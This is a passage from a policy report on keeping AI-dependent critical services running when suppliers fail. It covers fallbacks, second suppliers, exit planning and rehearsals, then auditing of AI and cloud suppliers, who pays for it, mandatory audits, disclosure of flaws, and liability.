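The alarm assistant can do harm by leaving something out, so it needs a different fixed safeguard. The control room could keep the complete, unsorted list of alarms on a second screen, and a simple timer could sound a siren if nobody acknowledges a live-cable alarm within two minutes. Because neither would depend on the model, the electricity company would no longer need to prove that the assistant never misses a live cable. It would still want evidence that the rankings save time, since that is the reason to buy the assistant.

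### Going back to manual work

A manual procedure protects people only if the staff can still carry it out. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or their own senses.

The number of people matters as much as their skill. Suppose a storm produces 600 alarms in ten minutes and a person needs five seconds to read each one. Reading them all takes 3,000 seconds, or ten minutes for five people. If the company has cut the night shift from five to two since it bought the assistant, it no longer has a manual fallback for storms. A simple program that sorts alarms by fixed rules would be a useful intermediate fallback, and the many control rooms that had one before they bought AI should keep it.

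### A second supplier

An operator can also pay for a second AI service and switch to it when the first one fails. The benefit depends almost entirely on whether the two fail separately. At 99.9% availability, as in the sample contract, each service can be down 0.1% of the time.

| Arrangement | Time with no service per year |
|---|---|
| One service, down 0.1% of the time | 8.8 hours |
| Two services that fail independently | 32 seconds |
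| Two services in one cloud region that is down 0.05% of the time | At least 4.4 hours |

If two services are each down 0.1% of the time and fail independently, both are down at once for an average of about 32 seconds a year. If they use the same cloud region, every failure of that region takes down both. If region failures cause half of each service's downtime, the operator has neither service for about 4.4 hours a year, roughly 500 times as long.

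Even with independent services, total downtime is rarely as low as 32 seconds a year. If the main service fails 12 times a year and staff take five minutes to notice and switch each time, the control room loses an hour. The reserve may also be unusable when needed, perhaps because a password has expired. If this happens one time in 20, the expected loss is 5% of the main service's 8.8 hours of annual downtime, or about 26 minutes a year.

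Besides sharing a region, the two services may depend on the same telephone line to the control room. Renting the same model from two clouds protects against the failure of one cloud, but a bad new version could arrive on both. Using two different models on one cloud protects against a bad version of one model, but the operator could lose both if the cloud fails. When a large provider fails, its other customers may also rush to the same alternative and overload it, so an operator should ask whether its contract with that provider reserves any capacity.

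### What an operator can take with it

A supplier can also disappear for good or withdraw, as agencies and contractors using Claude discovered in 2026. The Health Sector Coordinating Council considers unplanned endings more common with AI than with traditional software, because an AI product may depend on a model its seller does not control. DORA already requires European financial firms to plan how they would exit services that support critical functions, but a firm writing such a plan can easily overestimate how much will transfer.

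Prompts are text, so the software firm can copy them in a minute, but the council warns that a replacement model may not perform as well without thorough retesting. The private test set is probably the most valuable to bring, because the company can use it to compare the old and new assistants within a day. Logs of past rankings and corrections are also useful if the supplier returns them in a format other programs can read.

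A tuned model, one trained further on the operator's own data, is much harder to move. The sample contract gives the customer ownership of it, but if the base model is closed, the customer cannot run the tuned model without the original weights, which the developer will not hand over. The electricity company can reuse the training examples to tune a new model, so it should keep its own copy of them and expect to pay for the training again.

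Only some of the staff's skills carry over to a new assistant. After a year, control room staff know which abbreviations the old assistant misreads, but the new one will misread others. The 40 hours of help in the sample contract equal one engineer for one week, which may be enough to move the data but probably not to retrain three shifts.

### Keeping an open model in reserve

An operator can download an open-weight model and keep it. No supplier can retire that copy or change it without notice, and the operator can test exactly the file it will use. Even a fairly large model can fit on a single chip after compression, so a large electricity company could run one in its own building.

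The chip would sit idle most of the time, and someone would have to maintain the software around it. The reserve may also be worse than the main model, but the relevant comparison is with the manual procedure and the old sorting program on the private test set. A model that gets 85% of storms right may be a useful reserve if tired staff get 70%, but not worth the trouble if the old program already gets 84%. A small water company without specialists might do better by improving its manual procedure.

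### Rehearsing the exit

Two failures at ordinary cloud services show why an operator needs to rehearse its fallback plan. The planned fallback for AWS's support site did not work properly in the October 2025 outage. In May 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. UniSuper kept copies in two regions, but the deletion removed both. Backups with another provider helped the fund recover, though members could not reach their accounts for about a week.

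UniSuper's experience supports keeping a copy with a separate company, but it involved restoring stored data, not replacing an AI model. Restored data is the same as before, but an electricity company that switches models has a different assistant, even if all its files transfer intact.

The electricity company could rehearse on a calm day by switching the assistant to its reserve, running the private test set and timing how long it takes to get acceptable rankings. It could then turn off the reserve and have the night shift handle a replayed storm by hand. Nobody should have access to the main provider's cloud during the exercise, because the company may have stored its instructions for switching to the reserve there.

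## Who can do the checking, who pays, and would making it compulsory help?

An electricity company can rehearse the loss of its alarm assistant without outside help. To learn about the cloud provider's controls or the model's weights, it needs an assessor to whom the cloud provider or the model's developer will give access. Several kinds of organisation do this work, and each sees a different part of the supply chain.

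| Checker | What it can see | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Samples of a supplier's controls and records | The supplier that pays; the profession's reviewers |
| Certifiers | The supplier's management system, usually once a year | The supplier that pays; a national accreditation body, if they have sought accreditation |
| Specialist testers | The model or product, as far as the owner allows | Whoever hires them |
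| State institutes | Advanced models, mostly by agreement with the developer | Ministers |
| Financial regulators | Records, staff and premises of designated suppliers, under legal powers | Parliament and the courts |

The categories overlap. BSI, the British standards body, certifies management systems and also sells tests of algorithms, models and datasets. The state institutes have the narrowest focus. According to the UK government, its AI Security Institute concentrates on the security risks of advanced AI and on developers' evaluations, so it is unlikely to test an alarm assistant. The electricity company could hire a specialist tester to do that, although ISO/IEC would then class the work as a second-party check. For this purpose, the tester's competence and access to the alarm records matter more than that classification.

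### The UK government's plan for a profession

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government valued the country's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024, with 524 companies and about 12,500 workers. It thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 30% a year. Independent firms offering third-party assurance make up a relatively small part of the market.

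The government found that buyers cannot easily tell good assurance from bad. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues one. Technical standards are still developing. The government's roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

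Skilled people are scarce too. An auditor may need to understand machine learning, law and the customer's industry, and research with the Alan Turing Institute found no clear route into the job. Assurance firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. Even a skilled auditor can do little without information, which companies often do not provide, because some worry about trade secrets, some do not know what the auditor needs, and some have never kept the relevant records.

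The government considered three remedies: registering or certifying individual auditors, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals. Certifying methods might suggest a consensus that does not exist, and an accredited firm would find it harder to change its methods as the field improved. Certification is also slow. In a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms did not apply because of the cost.

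Work since then has mostly been preparatory. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. Its members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. In its first year it is supposed to produce a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a skills framework, and a statement of what information auditors need. techUK's *One year on* (2026) described the code, the skills framework and a map of information needs as under way in September.

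The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods and planned to take the first applications in spring 2026. In September techUK was still inviting views on what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The National Physical Laboratory has started a Centre for AI Measurement, which should help different auditors produce comparable results. UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.

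The plan makes sense for a young market, though some of its designers have an interest in the outcome. BCS had already called for registration of AI assurance professionals, and BSI sells assurance. The plan's main weakness is that better training does not change who hires the auditor. The code will be voluntary, so somebody who ignores it can still sell audits. The plan will not produce a certificate for the alarm assistant either, because the government left the certification of AI products out of its scope.

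### Why an auditor might be lenient

The supplier usually chooses and pays the auditor. The customer who relies on the report cannot easily tell whether the auditor was careful, because a careless audit of a bad supplier can produce the same clean opinion as a careful audit of a good one. If the auditor missed a problem, years may pass before anyone finds out.

Suppose an audit firm earns £40,000 a year from a software firm and expects to keep it as a client for five years. A critical report would raise the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of £60,000 in fees. A lenient report has a 2% chance of causing a scandal that costs the auditor £1 million, an expected loss of £20,000. The lenient report is therefore £40,000 cheaper for the auditor, and it remains cheaper until the chance of a scandal reaches 6%.

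The figures are invented, and many auditors would write the critical report anyway, but a supplier that wants a lenient auditor needs to find only one.

### An experiment with who chooses and pays

The best evidence that this problem can be fixed comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change how industrial plants got their audits.

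The law had required yearly audits since 1996, and each plant hired its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, plants could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to measure the pollution, so some auditors were probably not taking the measurements.

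The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put half of them under new rules for two years:

1. A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat was 20%, but not which readings the agency would choose.
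4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new rules cut these false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors. The plants, especially the dirtiest ones, which the regulator punished most severely, responded by polluting less.

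Because the researchers introduced all four changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, though other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Results from Gujarat's factories may also not apply to cloud computing. An inspector can measure a chimney again two weeks later, but a cloud provider may have replaced its AI model by then. A second tester would need the same version with the same settings, so the supplier would have to keep a copy.

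### Credit ratings and breast implants

Bond ratings provide a similar test of whether it matters who pays. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found in 2012 that Moody's then gave higher ratings to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's began charging the companies in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. That shift is hard to explain without the change in who paid, although this was not a randomised experiment.

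Duflo and colleagues cite later research comparing a rating agency paid by companies with one paid by investors, which found that their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. They also note that three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had supported making companies change their auditors regularly, but the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley reform of financial auditing did not require it.

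Product certification can fail even when the certifier is honest. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the German certifier PIP paid, had approved PIP's quality system for years. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. EU rules now require surprise visits to makers of medical devices at least once every five years. Surprise visits would help with a data centre too, but inspectors would still have to know which of thousands of machines to examine.

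### What banks and cloud providers told the regulators

Suppliers and customers both argued about assurance in the consultation on the British rules for critical third parties. The Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024) summarises 62 responses from technology companies, financial firms, trade associations, consultancies and law firms. This evidence covers only the financial sector.

The providers wanted regulators to rely as much as possible on the providers' existing certificates, tests and internal procedures. Financial firms wanted more accountability and information. They disagreed most clearly about the self-assessments that designated suppliers must write. The regulators had proposed giving customers a summary of these. Four respondents wanted customers to get the full document because a summary might be too vague. Two opposed sharing even a summary, and one of them argued that it would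 be a security risk and could make suppliers write less for the regulators.

The regulators mostly agreed with the customers. Under the final rules, a designated supplier must give its full yearly self-assessment, with sensitive details removed, to the financial firms that use its systemic services. It does not have to share the first one, which is only a preliminary check.

One respondent thought self-assessment would give suppliers too little reason to improve and asked for regular independent reviews. The regulators refused to make routine outside assurance compulsory, arguing that they could achieve the same result by ordering an expert review whenever one was justified. This costs less than yearly audits, but the regulators have to suspect a problem first. They can appoint the expert themselves or have the supplier do it, and the evidence from Gujarat supports the first option.

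### Would compulsory audits help?

The main argument for compulsion is that customers cannot get good evidence by asking for it. A rural water company cannot make a cloud provider submit to inspection, and even a large bank may get only what the provider already offers. This matters at least in finance, where problems at third parties were the leading cause of operational incidents reported to the FCA between 2022 and 2023. A legal duty would also stop suppliers from ending an audit once it became embarrassing.

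The old audits in Gujarat were compulsory, yet 29% of them contained false reports of compliance. A company that needs an audit report to stay open may want only the report, and may not care to learn what is wrong as a volunteer might. Compulsory audits can therefore lead companies to hire the cheapest auditor the regulator will accept. Making audits compulsory is likely to help only if somebody other than the supplier chooses the auditor, or if somebody repeats enough of the tests to catch false results.

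Cost is the most common objection. Twelve respondents to the British consultation said the regulators had underestimated the costs of the new rules, though none supplied alternative figures. A fixed cost is hardest on small suppliers. A £100,000 audit costs 5% of annual revenue for a software firm with revenue of £2 million, but a negligible share for a cloud company with £100 billion. If every AI supplier needed an audit, some small firms would leave the market and operators would depend even more on the large ones. Brundage and colleagues avoid much of this problem by concentrating their audits on frontier developers. A regulator could begin with the suppliers that many operators share.

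Even light rules may strengthen large suppliers. Twelve respondents feared that customers would treat designation as a sign of quality and move to designated companies, which the Bank of England and the other regulators called the "halo effect". Nine doubted that restrictions on advertising would entirely prevent this. The regulators replied that designated suppliers would also bear extra costs, and that a bank cannot justify its choice of supplier merely by pointing to the designation. Five respondents worried instead that these costs would put designated companies at a disadvantage. Nobody could test either prediction then, because the Treasury had not yet designated anyone. The regulators could do so now by comparing the market shares of the four companies designated in July 2026 before and after that date.

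An audit can also create false confidence. If the law required an audit of the alarm assistant now, the auditor would find no agreed standard for ranking alarms in a storm. The auditor would probably check documents instead, and the electricity company might mistake the result for evidence that the rankings were good. This problem is much smaller for cloud security, where auditors have had years to agree on what to check. The risk of an audit leaking the supplier's secrets is easier to manage, because auditors can work on the supplier's premises or inside a secure enclave.

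### Making providers publish their flaws

Customers could also learn more if cloud providers had to publish information themselves. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, argues that providers operate without public accountability because most of what they disclose about security flaws is voluntary.

When a flaw in ordinary software becomes public, it usually gets a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier so that customers can find and fix it. Cloud providers often repair flaws in their own services without any action by the customer, and they do not consistently disclose those flaws. In 2024 Microsoft and Google announced that they would issue CVE identifiers for critical cloud flaws, but each company decides which flaws are critical. A flaw without an identifier cannot appear in the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

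The silence can hide problems that several clouds share. In July 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz revealed a flaw in Nvidia software that many AI services use to keep customers' programs apart. The Atlantic Council says nobody systematically checks whether a flaw found in one cloud also exists in others. Community projects keep public lists of cloud flaws, but they cannot force providers to contribute.

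The think tank wants the US government to set up a shared system for data on cloud flaws and to agree disclosure practices with Britain and the EU. It also wants Congress to restore the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the 2023 intrusion at Microsoft before the government dissolved it in early 2025. Unlike the old board, the new one could compel evidence.

Publishing flaws is cheaper than auditing every provider, and it gives small customers the same information as large ones. Fixing a flaw before publishing it limits the risk of helping attackers, though another cloud may still have the same flaw. But disclosure covers only the flaws somebody has found. A provider that looked harder would have more to publish, so customers who just counted flaws might punish the more careful company.

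### Ways of paying

If the supplier pays, all its customers share the cost through the prices it charges. This is simple, and it is how SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates are funded. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that the money can still come from the supplier as long as the supplier does not choose the auditor or set the fee.

Customers can pool their money instead, as European banks may do for audits of cloud providers. If 50 electricity companies shared a £200,000 test of the model behind their assistants, each would pay £4,000. But a company that refused to join might still learn the result. Bond rating agencies are often said to have stopped charging investors partly because photocopiers made it easy to share ratings without paying. Pooling works best if the members already have an industry body to collect the money and can agree on what to test.

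Insurers have good reason to want honest audits, because they lose money when a customer's system fails. techUK reports that they are already considering assurance when they decide on coverage. But an insurer mostly cares about losses that its policy covers. One cloud failure could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day, so insurers tend to limit that risk. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has also required its cyber policies to exclude some of the attacks that matter most for critical infrastructure, namely state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function.

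A regulator can also charge a levy. DORA already makes designated providers pay for their oversight, roughly in proportion to their turnover. Britain has not settled its method. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that the three financial regulators asked on 24 November 2026 for views on the principles for charging, what to base the charges on, the fee model and how to calculate the fees. Responses are due by 19 January 2027. The regulators have also asked designated suppliers, and others that expect designation, for data on their income from systemic services.

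How the regulators divide the charge greatly affects what each supplier pays. The Treasury designated four suppliers in July 2026 and five more in November. If oversight of all nine cost £9 million a year, an equal split would charge each supplier £1 million. If the regulators instead charged in proportion to income from systemic services, a cloud company that earned half of the total would pay £4.5 million. Charging by income is easier on smaller suppliers, but a cloud company would first have to separate that income from the rest of its sales. Nine respondents to the earlier consultation noted that suppliers may pass such costs on to financial firms. The charge would still serve its purpose, since those firms benefit from the oversight.

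A levy pays for third-party assurance only if the regulators it funds use some of the money to hire independent testers.

### Who is liable when an assured component fails

Suppose the alarm assistant ranks an alarm about a live cable last and somebody is hurt, even though all the suppliers behind the assistant have clean audit reports. The electricity company remains responsible for running its network safely. It can try to recover its losses from the software firm under their contract, but suppliers usually cap what they will pay. It has no contract with the model developer, the cloud provider or their auditors.

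The injured person may soon have a stronger claim in the EU than the electricity company. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. It lets people claim for injury or damage to their private property without proving that the maker was careless, but businesses cannot use it to recover their own losses. Claimants have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, and a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. The maker of a defective component, which could include the model developer, can also be liable. Having a certificate does not automatically protect a company from liability.

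The directive does not make auditors or certifiers liable, and their liability under other law varies. In the 1990 Caparo case, Britain's highest court decided that auditors of a company's yearly accounts did not generally owe a duty of care to investors who relied on those accounts to buy shares. An audit report on a cloud provider is different because the auditor knows that customers will rely on it, but such reports usually limit who may do so. The electricity company is two contracts away from the cloud provider, so it would probably not be among those allowed to rely on the report.

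The PIP breast implant case shows how uncertain claims against certifiers are. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices itself, but had to act if there were signs that something was wrong. The German patient who brought that case lost, but French appeal courts found the certifier, TÜV, negligent in 2021, more than ten years after the fraud was discovered.

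Greater liability would give auditors a reason to be careful, and could raise the £1 million cost of a scandal in the earlier example. But if one mistake about a large cloud provider could bring claims from thousands of customers, few audit firms could buy enough insurance to take the job. A cap on damages would keep them in the market, and they would still have a reason to be careful if the cap were much larger than the profit from keeping a client happy.
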